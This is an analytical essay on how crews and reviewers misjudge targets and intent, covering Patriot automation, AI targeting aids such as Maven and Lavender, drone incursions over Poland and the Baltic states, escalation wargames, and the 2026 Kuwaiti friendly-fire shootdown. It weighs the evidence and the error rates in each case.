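Habits that suit one level of threat can fail at another, whether people or machines are in charge. Suppose a ship's operator needs 20 seconds to examine a suspicious track and has a minute before a missile would hit. The operator can examine a single track three different ways, but if twelve appear together, nine will go unexamined. A crew trained to face twelve tracks at once will fire on a single track without using the time it has to check. If the crew is used to single tracks, it may try to examine all twelve and lose the ship.

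The Patriot crews had learned the first habit but faced something closer to the second situation. The Stark's crew had the opposite problem after months of harmless Iraqi flights. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, and that operators who supervise too closely could then be overwhelmed. But he criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it. Crews' habits also changed more slowly than the system's mode, which they could switch in a moment.

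The Army has changed some of this by accepting that the system can be wrong and teaching operators how to question a classification. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. After working with the system for 35 years, he concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its setting.

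### The school at Minab

Most people who review targets from AI decision-support software are not facing an incoming missile, and they may have hours or days to check a fixed target such as a building. Time should therefore be less of a problem for them than it was for Patriot crews, but they depend just as much on independent information.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

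The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Outdated intelligence is therefore a natural explanation. A target record from before the wall would have correctly described the building as part of a military compound, but would have been wrong for at least nine years by the time of the strike.

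The images do not prove that explanation. Planners could have meant the missile for another building on the base, or they could have had recent information and misread it. An investigator would need the target record, including its date, sources and the names of those who last reviewed it.

Whether Maven, the Pentagon's AI software for analyzing intelligence and helping to find targets, contributed to the strike is a separate question. Livingstone reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Someone defending the software could reply that the old record would have led to a strike on the same building even if an analyst had found it in a paper file. Both could be right. The software could have contributed without choosing the school, for example by presenting a record without its age, or by producing targets faster than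 people could compare them with new images. But the school's destruction alone is not evidence that Maven did either.

If the record was old, the data were wrong, but the checking was probably inadequate too. The wall was visible from space, so a reviewer who compared a recent image with the record could have seen that something had changed. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and checking a recent image of a fixed building is usually feasible. Orders may also have contributed if they required so many targets on the first day that reviewers had no time to check. Each explanation would require a different remedy, and only the first would mainly concern the quality of the database.

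### What a score can leave out

A confidence score can make an old record look as reliable as a new one. If 3% of the military buildings in a hypothetical database pass into civilian use each year, about 26% will have changed after ten years. If the software is 95% sure that one of these buildings was military when it was recorded ten years ago, the chance that it is military now is only about 70%. The screen may still show 95%, because that score was correct for the old evidence.

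It is just as easy to hide a small sample. A developer might report that a classifier was right 90% of the time after testing it on 10 buildings or on 1,000. With 9 correct out of 10, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 900 correct out of 1,000, it is probably between 88% and 92%. A reviewer who sees only "90%" can't tell which range applies.

Another problem is that ranked lists show only how candidates compare with one another, so one always ranks first, even if the evidence for it is weak. If a force strikes its best-supported targets first, the top candidate on the twentieth day may rest on weaker evidence than the fiftieth candidate did on the first day, even though the list looks the same.

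Showing the age and source of each record would help with all of this, but only if the reviewer can ask for a newer one. A reviewer who learns that an image is ten years old and has no other image must either refuse the target or guess, so it matters whether the reviewer has the authority to refuse.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. His report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. According to the officers, an early check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time.

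The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. According to the military, analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and military directives.

The military and the officers partly disagree about what the software was, but their accounts of the length of the review may not conflict, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they said happened. An office can have demanding rules and still review a target in 20 seconds, particularly when superiors want many targets. However, the officers were few and anonymous, and one person's routine may not have been everyone's.

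If the officers' account is accurate, the review could catch very little. Among 1,000 people marked by a system that is right 90% of the time, 100 would be wrongly marked. Checking only that each person is a man would remove any women among the 100 but none of the men. A male civil defense worker with a militant's old phone would pass. The reviewer would have lacked time and independent information, though more time with the same file might not have helped much. The main errors would then have been the orders that accepted such a check and the decision to treat a 10% error rate as good enough, more than any one officer's inattention.

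Records could settle much of this dispute. Logs of when reviewers opened and approved each file would show how long reviews took. The share of proposals that reviewers rejected would be even more informative. If 10% of proposals were wrong and reviewers rejected 0.5%, they caught at most one error in twenty, even if every rejection was correct. A very low rejection rate would make it hard to believe that reviewers had examined the proposals thoroughly and independently, though a high rate would not prove that they had rejected the right ones.

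## Reading the intent behind an uncrewed aircraft or vessel

A crew watching an uncrewed aircraft or vessel approach often has nobody to ask about its intent and may have no way to find out who controls it, whereas an analyst who doubts a target file can ask for a newer image of the building.

A crew can radio the pilot of an unknown aircraft, and a fighter can fly alongside and rock its wings, the international signal for "follow me". A small drone has no one aboard to hear the call or see the signal. Its operator may have only a narrow camera view, and some drones fly to preset coordinates with no operator. Large military drones are a partial exception, because they can relay radio calls to a distant operator.

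States, militias and hobbyists can fly the same cheap drone models, and even a drone's parts can mislead observers about who sent it. Some of the Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025 carried SIM cards from Polish phone companies, according to an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026).

A drone's course is also unreliable evidence of what anyone wanted it to do. Jamming can cut off its satellite navigation, causing it to drift. Spoofing gives it a false position, so it steers steadily toward the wrong place.

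It can also be hard to tell what an uncrewed vessel is for. A small one may be carrying scientific instruments or, like the boats Ukraine has used against Russian warships, explosives. In September 2022 an Iranian frigate seized two unarmed American Saildrones, sailing craft that collect data at sea. They had no crew to explain their purpose, and Iran said they had endangered shipping.

### Sender, purpose and next move

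A crew facing an uncrewed aircraft or vessel needs to know who sent it, whether its approach is deliberate, and what it will do next. Only the last question directly concerns hostile intent. Answers to the first two are evidence about intent, but answering one question does not settle the others.

In February 2026 a Swedish patrol boat was following a Russian intelligence ship in the Öresund, the strait between Sweden and Denmark, when the ship launched a drone. The drone headed toward Malmö, where the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle was at anchor. The Swedish crew knew who had sent the drone only because it had been watching the ship. The drone's course looked deliberate, but it could have been going to film the carrier or to hit it.

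The crew jammed the drone, which vanished from radar and either flew back or fell into the sea. Jamming was a sensible choice because it required much less certainty about the drone's purpose than firing a missile would have.

### The drones over Poland

On the night of September 9, 2025, drones began crossing into Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and they kept crossing for about seven hours. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk put the number at 21 and that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Prosecutors later counted more than 30 drones, which had come down in 27 places. Most therefore fell without being shot down, some because they ran out of fuel.

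The prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita, they traced the flights to mobile launchers in Russia and Russian-occupied territory but could not identify who ordered or directed the operation.

The investigators' conclusion about whether the incursion was deliberate is classified. The newspaper reports that they lean toward thinking Russia wanted to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. The number of drones supports this, since one stray drone is much easier to explain as an accident than thirty. But the same jamming could have diverted many of them at once, so the number is weaker evidence than it would be if each drone had to stray independently.

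Most of the drones were unarmed Gerberas, a type Russia often uses as a decoy to draw fire because it resembles an attack drone. While they were in the air, the commander who had to decide whether to fire could not be sure they were unarmed.

The one house damaged that night was in the village of Wyryki-Wola. A news agency caption printed with Liang's article attributed the damage to debris from a Russian drone. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) reports that prosecutors confirmed a year later that an AIM-9X missile from a Dutch F-35 had hit the house. They did not disclose whether the missile had missed its target or malfunctioned. The explosion also damaged other buildings and two cars but hurt nobody, according to NV's *Через рік після російської атаки. У Польщі закрили справу про влучання ракети* (2026).

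Two more missiles missed and hit farmland and a forest. At least three missiles therefore landed in Poland, about as many as the drones that pilots are known to have destroyed.

The prosecutors found that the military had acted lawfully and followed its procedures. The Polish general Roman Polko told Rzeczpospolita that fighters and their missiles are poorly suited to shooting at drones, but that the drones might have flown on to an arms factory or an apartment block in Lublin. Both points seem right. The decision to fire was defensible given what the commander knew, and the poor choice of weapons had been made well before that night.

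### Stray drones from a friendly country

In 2026 most of the drones that worried the Baltic states were probably Ukrainian. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports near the Gulf of Finland, and some of its drones ended up in Finland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. In March one struck the chimney of an Estonian power station. On May 7 one exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, and damaged four empty tanks. Latvian forces had not shot it down, and the defense minister accepted responsibility and resigned.

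Twelve days later a Romanian F-16 on a NATO mission shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, after officials had waited until they could do so without endangering people on the ground. Further shootdowns followed:

- In June a French jet destroyed a drone over Latvia, as Sytas and Laizans (2026), in *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*, reported.
- In August NATO jets shot down another, according to Euronews' *NATO Baltic Air Policing jets shoot down drone over Latvia* (2026). The authorities were still investigating its origin when Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace* appeared.
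- By mid-September NATO had made its first shootdown over Lithuania, according to YAC News' *Nato jets battle Russian drones over Europe as eastern-flank incursions escalate* (2026).

NATO did not shoot down every drone it followed. On November 11, one crossed all three Baltic states while fighters pursued it. UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone* describes the drone and the jets near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, but does not say that anyone destroyed it. Pilots would have had good reason to hold fire over a city. On other occasions, they had no target. In May, Latvian sensors missed a drone that exploded in a lake, and the armed forces lost track of another and could not say whether it had left the country or crashed.

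Ukraine says Russia deliberately diverts Ukrainian drones toward these countries by electronic means. If so, Russia intended the approach and Ukraine did not. Latvian officials investigating the May 7 incident also considered whether Russia had launched captured Ukrainian drones. Because of that possibility, identifying wreckage as a Ukrainian model would not establish who sent the drone.

Knowing who sent a drone could also have misled a crew about the danger. Most of the Russian drones in Poland carried no explosives. A Ukrainian drone that came down in Finland in March carried a live warhead, but a crew that fired only on drones from hostile states would not have fired on it.

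Cruise missiles are easier to assess because hobbyists don't fly them. When one crashed in eastern Poland in July 2026, investigators identified it from the wreckage as a Russian Kh-101 made near Moscow earlier that year, according to mfor.hu's *Nem tévedtek a lengyelek az orosz légtérsértéssel kapcsolatban*. Three more entered Poland in November, according to UA.News' *Drone violates Latvian airspace, NATO scrambles fighter jets*. But even a firm identification does not show whether the missile was aimed at Poland or strayed from an attack on Ukraine.

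### Looking harder and finding more

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that monitors the continent's airspace, had been filtering slow objects out of its radar data to keep out birds and other clutter. It relaxed the filters and began to find more objects. On February 10, 11 and 12, American fighters shot down three of them, off Alaska, over the Yukon and over Lake Huron.

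Searchers recovered none of the three. President Biden said on February 16 that they were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions. An Illinois hobby club had lost contact with a small balloon near Alaska, and the balloon's projected path put it over the Yukon on the day of the second shootdown. The club could not prove that the fighter had hit its balloon.

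Relaxing a radar's filter changes the share of contacts that are intruders. Suppose a radar shows 50 slow contacts a month, one of which is a spy balloon. With the filter relaxed, it shows 500, two of which are spy balloons. The operators now miss fewer intruders, but the chance that a contact is a spy balloon has dropped from 2% to 0.4%. Meanwhile, finding a real spy balloon has made everyone expect more of them. NORAD's operators and their superiors were in roughly this position, though nobody knows the true numbers.

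Officials said that objects at those altitudes could endanger airliners, which was a reason to remove the three objects whoever had sent them. They did not claim that the objects had shown hostile intent. A hobby balloon of that kind weighs very little, so the danger was probably small, but the pilots had struggled to identify the objects they were passing at high speed.

Hobbyists' balloons often broadcast their positions, and enthusiasts follow them online. If the Yukon object was the club's balloon, officials could have identified it by asking the right people. They had hours to do this, but it was not an obvious check at the time.

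Sightings by the public produce even more false contacts than a relaxed radar filter. When people in New Jersey and nearby states began reporting drones in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips within a few weeks. About 100, or 2%, produced leads it thought worth following up. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, airplanes, helicopters and stars.

The remaining 98% of tips were not all false, since a tip can describe a real drone without giving investigators a lead. A single helicopter can also prompt dozens of tips. In autumn 2025, several European airports closed after similar reports, often with no wreckage or recording to confirm them. A count of "drone incidents" that combines such reports with the wreckage in Poland is a poor measure of how many drones were present.

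### Is shooting down a drone a cheap mistake?

The argument for firing readily is that nobody is aboard a drone, so destroying a harmless one costs its owner money, while leaving an armed one alone may get people killed, as it did at Tower 22. If leaving an armed drone alone is 100 times as bad as destroying a harmless one, shooting is the better choice under the firing rule whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%.

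A contact that appears uncrewed may have people aboard. The Gettysburg's crew and Patriot operators in Iraq both mistook American fighters for missiles. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed after Russian air defenses damaged it near Grozny, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin later said that Ukrainian drones had been in the area and that two Russian missiles had exploded near the jet. His account shows that defending against drones can kill airline passengers, although it does not establish whether the operators mistook the airliner for a drone.

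Even a small chance that a supposed drone is carrying passengers can dominate the expected harm of shooting it down. If killing an aircraft's passengers is 10,000 times as bad as destroying a harmless drone, a one-in-a-thousand chance that passengers are aboard makes a mistaken shootdown about 11 times as bad on average as it would be if the object were certainly a drone. Before American pilots fired on the object off Alaska in 2023, they flew past it and judged that nobody was aboard. That check is valuable even if it doesn't help identify who sent the object.

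Falling debris and stray missiles are a separate cost, because they can do harm whether or not the contact is hostile. With D as the expected damage from the weapon and the wreckage, and F and H again as the costs of firing wrongly and holding fire wrongly, the firing rule becomes

p > (F + D) / (F + H).

With F at 1, H at 100 and no risk to people below, the threshold is the 1% given above. If D is 10 because the drone is over a village, the threshold rises to 11%. The Estonian decision to wait follows this reasoning, since waiting lowered D. Waiting would have been a mistake, however, if the drone had been about to reach its target.

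The third objection is that the owner may retaliate. This objection is the hardest to assess from real incidents, because states rarely lose a drone and a crewed aircraft in otherwise identical circumstances.

The closest thing to a natural comparison comes from 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October and a Russian jet in November. Lin-Greenberg (2022) recounts in *Wargame of Drones* that Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone but responded to the loss of the jet with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The loss of the jet may also have provoked more anger simply because it came second.

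Writers disagree about whether another case shows restraint or escalation. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Lin-Greenberg treats this as an example of restraint, because the United States replied with a cyberattack and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military journal, treats it as escalation, because Trump ordered airstrikes and canceled them less than an hour before they were due. The loss of a drone evidently did not rule out a strike, though the absence of casualties seems to have helped prevent one.

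### Seven games with one difference

To isolate the effect of a crew, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five acted as American military planners in a dispute between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died. Everything else was the same. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

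None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crewed aircraft did. The drone teams proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future flights and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Members of these teams joked about the loss but also worried that ignoring it would invite further attacks.

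Lin-Greenberg says that seven games are too few for statistical inference, but the split is still unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to exactly those three teams only one time in 35.

The games cannot show whether the teams reacted to the presence of a crew or to the four deaths. A survey experiment with 158 American officers helps separate the two because it also included versions in which the pilot survived. On a scale from no action to a limited airstrike, officers chose stronger responses for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

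These results support one part of the argument for firing readily, that an owner who loses one drone will probably respond mildly. They do not show how political leaders would respond, or how an owner would respond to repeated losses, which Lin-Greenberg expects to be more provocative. All the participants were American, and a state with few drones might value each one more.

Mild responses may also encourage more shootdowns, an effect Lin-Greenberg reports finding in another of his wargames. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each operation less likely to escalate. The total danger depends on both. Ten incidents, each with a 10% chance of escalation, would produce one escalation on average, but 50 incidents, each with a 3% chance, would produce 1.5.

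### A longer game with autonomous systems

Lin-Greenberg's teams made only one decision. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that continued through several moves, run by RAND, an American research institute. The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, has published an account of the moves.

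In the game, China's AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first loss of life. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, causing casualties, and the fleet withdrew.

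The Chinese players may have thought that attacks on uncrewed craft carried little risk, which was true of each attack on its own. But the losses accumulated until the allies would no longer tolerate them, and the allied response killed people. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's warning about repeated attacks.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the foundation's account, however, the allied players apparently chose to sink the submarine, which suggests that the most serious step was not inadvertent. The machines contributed a blockade that nobody on the other side understood and targets that seemed safe to attack. RAND also ran no comparison game with only crewed forces, so it cannot show that players would have escalated less without autonomous systems.

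According to the foundation, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The allies in the game were closer to the safer arrangement, but they gave up the initiative to China.

### When a fault looks like an attack

Suppose a software fault sends several of a navy's uncrewed boats toward another country's warship. Because the boats run the same software, they all turn at the same moment, and the warship's crew sees a coordinated maneuver. The boats' owner may need hours to work out what went wrong. If it says the approach was an accident, the crew has little reason to believe it at first, since an attacker would say the same thing.

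Tension makes an accidental border crossing by a drone look less likely, but crises also bring more jamming, which can send more drones off course. If faults send nine drones across a border in a quiet month and a hostile neighbor deliberately sends one, any given drone has a 10% chance of being deliberate. If the neighbor sends nine during a crisis and the number of stray drones stays the same, the chance rises to 50%. If jamming raises the number of stray drones to 81, the chance falls back to 10%. Observers who account for the neighbor's hostility but not the jamming will greatly overestimate how many crossings are deliberate.

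Rules could prevent some accidents at sea. Breaking Defense reports that after a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution, the Center for a New American Security urged Washington to take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions between uncrewed American and Chinese craft.

There is little direct evidence that one side has mistaken a machine's error for an attack. The Forge relies on the Vincennes case, saying that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and that Iran's leaders saw the shootdown as deliberate. Iran's leaders did see it that way, but the ship's recordings show that the crew, not Aegis, misidentified the airliner. Iran's belief also did not widen the war. Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America, but Iran accepted a UN cease-fire resolution about two weeks later.

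The essay's example of uncontrolled escalation does not involve a machine's error either. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defenses and positions near Damascus before Russia intervened. Israel later said the drone carried explosives. If that is true, Israel had read the drone's purpose correctly, and the fighting began with a real attack.

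States have sometimes avoided the mistake. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine. Early reports blamed Russia, but within a day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile. They could wait because the explosion was over, but a captain has to decide how to respond to an approaching drone before it reaches the ship.

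Trust between governments also affects how they interpret an accident. When Ukrainian drones landed in Finland, Ukraine apologized, saying that it had sent none there and that Russian interference was the likely cause. The Finnish prime minister also suspected jamming. After drones entered Poland in September 2025, Russia said that it had not planned to hit anything there, but Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk insisted that the incursion was no mistake.

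## Whether gray-zone operations really produce more errors

Montgomery thinks that people who have only minutes to decide make errors more often in the gray zone than elsewhere. Her claim does not cover governments, which can take days to decide whether a border crossing was an accident.

She seems to reason that gray-zone contacts are harder to identify and their intent is harder to judge. Hard judgments fail more often when time is short, so decisions about force should fail more often in the gray zone than elsewhere. This follows only if everything else is equal, which would require gray-zone crews to have no more time, no more help and no stricter rules than other crews.

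She is right about intent, since a crew in open war can fire on a recognized enemy without judging its intent. But war makes some contacts harder to identify, because more military aircraft are in the air, jamming is heavier and equipment breaks down under constant use. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* argues that the risk of friendly fire "rises exponentially" near air defenses on their highest alert, though it gives no figures. Airlines, however, tend to avoid battlefields but keep flying through gray zones, so more passengers are at risk of being shot down by mistake there. The Soviet Union was at peace with South Korea in 1983 when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people.

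The experiments on haste and stress support the second step, at least for errors in general. But people often have less time to decide in war than in the gray zone. Drones crossed into Poland over seven hours in September 2025, while the Patriot crew that hit the British Tornado had about one minute to decide.

Extra time does not always prevent errors in hard judgments. In August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber attacked the airport. Three days later, a strike team based in Qatar was looking for the next bomber and wrongly identified an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, as a threat. The team followed his car for about eight hours before a strike killed him and nine other civilians. Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that the inspector general found a flawed interpretation of the intelligence but no violation of law.

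### Compared with what average

Montgomery does not say what her "average" covers. The gray zone probably produces more failures than quiet peacetime patrols, on which crews almost never consider firing, but few people would dispute that. Crews make far more force decisions in war, so an average over all such decisions would consist mostly of wartime ones. The relevant comparison is therefore with open war.

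The answer also depends on what the errors are divided by. The figures below are invented, and each column covers one year.

| | Gray zone | Open war |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Force decisions | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2 | 20 |
| Errors per 100 decisions | 4 | 2 |
| Errors per 10,000 contacts | 1 | 4 |
| Errors per year | 2 | 20 |

Gray-zone operations produce twice as many errors per decision, but a quarter as many per contact and a tenth as many per year. Montgomery writes of a "likelihood" of judgment failures, which most naturally means errors per decision.

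Published figures usually come in other forms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in operations against Iran between late February and early October 2026. Friendly fire destroyed three of them, all F-15Es, over Kuwait. This is a total for one war, and it does not include the number of times anyone considered firing or the attacks that crews wrongly let through.

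Friendly fire also accounts for three of the four F-15Es the Air Force lost in the campaign (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). That share is high partly because Iran shot down only one. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American combat deaths, or 24%. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total, even though American troops would have been no better at recognizing one another.

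Studies of civilian harm have a similar limitation. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organization CNA, examined many incidents in which US forces hurt civilians and found that troops had often mistaken the civilians for combatants. Researchers can learn from such work what share of harmful incidents began with a misidentification, but they would also need records of decisions that harmed nobody to learn how often a decision to fire or hold fire goes wrong.

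The Patriot record from Iraq in 2003 is unusual because analysts can use it to calculate an error rate per engagement and a rough error rate per opportunity for a mistake. Both rates come from open war, so a fair comparison would need the same rates for gray-zone operations.

Even matching figures for gray-zone and wartime operations could mislead. Gray-zone crews seldom fire, and few of their contacts are hostile, so a larger share of their shots may hit harmless targets even if they judge as well as wartime crews. The low base rate of hostile contacts can cause this by itself, as it did with the invented classifier.

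### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The Kuwait shootdowns are the most recent large error from an open war. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15s during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The jets went down at 7:03 a.m. Kuwait time on March 2, and all six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

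Reports soon blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, although the term "air defenses" had suggested missiles fired from the ground. The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the jets. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. One of the American pilots was reportedly shot down again a month later, by Iran.

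Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the claim that a single fighter hit all three jets uncorroborated, though the damage is at least consistent with it. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that one F-15E spun to the ground with its tails missing and its engines on fire, and that everyone aboard the three jets survived. TWZ thought this fitted small missiles fired from behind better than the heavier ones that ground batteries use.

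The official account does not explain why the pilot fired. An unverified video, discussed in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026), seems to show the Kuwaiti jet attacking from within visual range. If the video is genuine, the pilot could probably have recognized the aircraft by sight. One fighter pilot who analyzed the evidence asked whether the Kuwaiti pilot had attacked an ally on purpose. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* describes that as possible but hard to believe.

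Pilots can misidentify aircraft even after seeing them up close. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq flew past two US Army Black Hawks, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Kuwaiti pilot may have made the same kind of mistake.

Equipment could also have contributed. Barın Kayaoğlu, a historian in Ankara, told Anadolu Agency that forces change their IFF codes periodically and that a unit sometimes flies with old ones, especially if people have to update them by hand. But a former pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that even a switched-off transponder is "not a basis to engage" an aircraft that shows no hostile intent.

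The Kuwaiti pilot had some reason to expect Iranian jets if an alleged Iranian raid took place. NBC News reported in April, citing anonymous officials, that an Iranian F-5 fighter had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait. In June, three men who said they had flown the mission claimed on Iranian state television that two F-5s took part and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at F-15s heading toward Iran. A Kuwaiti pilot chasing the raiders home might have met American jets flying the same way.

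There are good reasons to doubt this account. ASL19's *The Iranian F-5 Strike in Kuwait* (2026) points out that NBC provided no visual evidence and that Iranian officials had not mentioned the raid before the broadcast. The US government had still not confirmed the raid when TWZ's *Iranian F-5s Bombing U.S. Forces In Kuwait Should Be A Wake-Up Call* (2026) appeared. The dates also fit poorly, because the men said they attacked on March 1, the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third day. CENTCOM did list Iranian aircraft separately from drones, which slightly supports the claim that crewed jets were attacking somewhere.

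According to Valduga, public information as of late September did not fully explain the misidentification. Whether the pilot's decision was a judgment failure depends on what controllers had told him and how close he was to the jets. If he could see them clearly and nobody had identified them as Iranian, his decision is hard to defend.

The case counts against the idea that gray-zone ambiguity is the main cause of such errors. Iran was openly attacking Kuwait, so the difficulty was in telling friend from enemy, not peace from war. The 2003 Patriot accidents and the Gettysburg's launch also happened during open combat. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, attributes the launch partly to rushed training and failed equipment, problems a ship can have anywhere. These cases don't refute Montgomery, however, since war may produce more accidents simply because crews make many more decisions.

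### Why the famous cases mislead

People know about the Vincennes because it shot down an airliner and killed 290 people. If a captain correctly holds fire as an airliner approaches, the decision will probably appear only in the ship's log.

Suppose crews in gray-zone operations encounter 1,000 harmless aircraft, shoot down 10 and spare the other 990. If every shootdown leads to a public inquiry but only one in 100 decisions to hold fire becomes known, a researcher will find about 20 cases, half of them failures, even though the true failure rate is 1%.

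Errors may also get more attention in the gray zone than in war. Mistakenly destroying an airliner causes an international crisis when the countries involved are not at war, but a similar mistake in a large war may get less attention. If so, gray-zone errors would look more common, relative to wartime errors, than they are.

Some counts of peaceful encounters exist. The Pentagon documented more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, none of which ended in a shooting. By the rule of thumb used for the Iraqi flights near the Stark, 180 encounters without a shooting are still compatible with a rate of about one shooting per 60 encounters. The Chinese pilots generally knew whose aircraft they were intercepting, so these encounters provide little evidence about mistaken identity.

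In the month before the Vincennes shot down an airliner, American ships in the Persian Gulf area challenged aircraft by radio 150 times and shot none of them down. Including the airliner, the rate is one wrong engagement in about 150 challenges. But that month is well documented only because the shootdown followed, and an ordinary month would have given a rate of zero.

Mistaken decisions to hold fire are even harder to count. If a crew doesn't respond to an attack and the missile misses, or the attacker abandons the attempt, nobody may ever realize that the crew should have fired. Counting successful attacks does not solve the problem, because in some of them, like the drone strike on Port Shuaiba, nobody had a chance to fire. The Army's report on that strike is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 pages entirely blacked out, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’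 to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Even a thorough investigation may therefore give outside researchers little usable information.

### Strict rules or sudden changes

Gray-zone rules might change which errors crews make without making their judgment worse. Montgomery recalls that naval crews in the Gulf region operated under "disciplined restraint" from 2008 to 2011, and writes that a similar hold-your-fire approach persisted in the Pacific. Such rules require more evidence before a crew fires, so they should lead crews to fire wrongly less often and hold fire wrongly more often.

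Suppose 10 of 10,000 contacts are attackers and a crew has a sensitivity of 1.5. With its cutoff halfway between the two groups, the crew would fire on about 2,260 harmless contacts and miss two attackers. With a stricter cutoff that limits firing to 6.7% of harmless contacts, it would fire on about 670 and miss five attackers. The stricter cutoff produces 70% fewer errors but makes the crew more than twice as likely to miss an attacker. A navy that cares mainly about losing ships might reasonably consider the stricter cutoff worse.

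The Stark fits this hypothesis reasonably well, as does Montgomery's fictional scene, in which a ship is lost because its launcher is locked. The Vincennes doesn't fit, because local guidance had ships label contacts from Iran as assumed enemies even though war had not been declared. Gray-zone rules are evidently not always strict, so researchers would need to record the actual orders instead of inferring them from the political situation.

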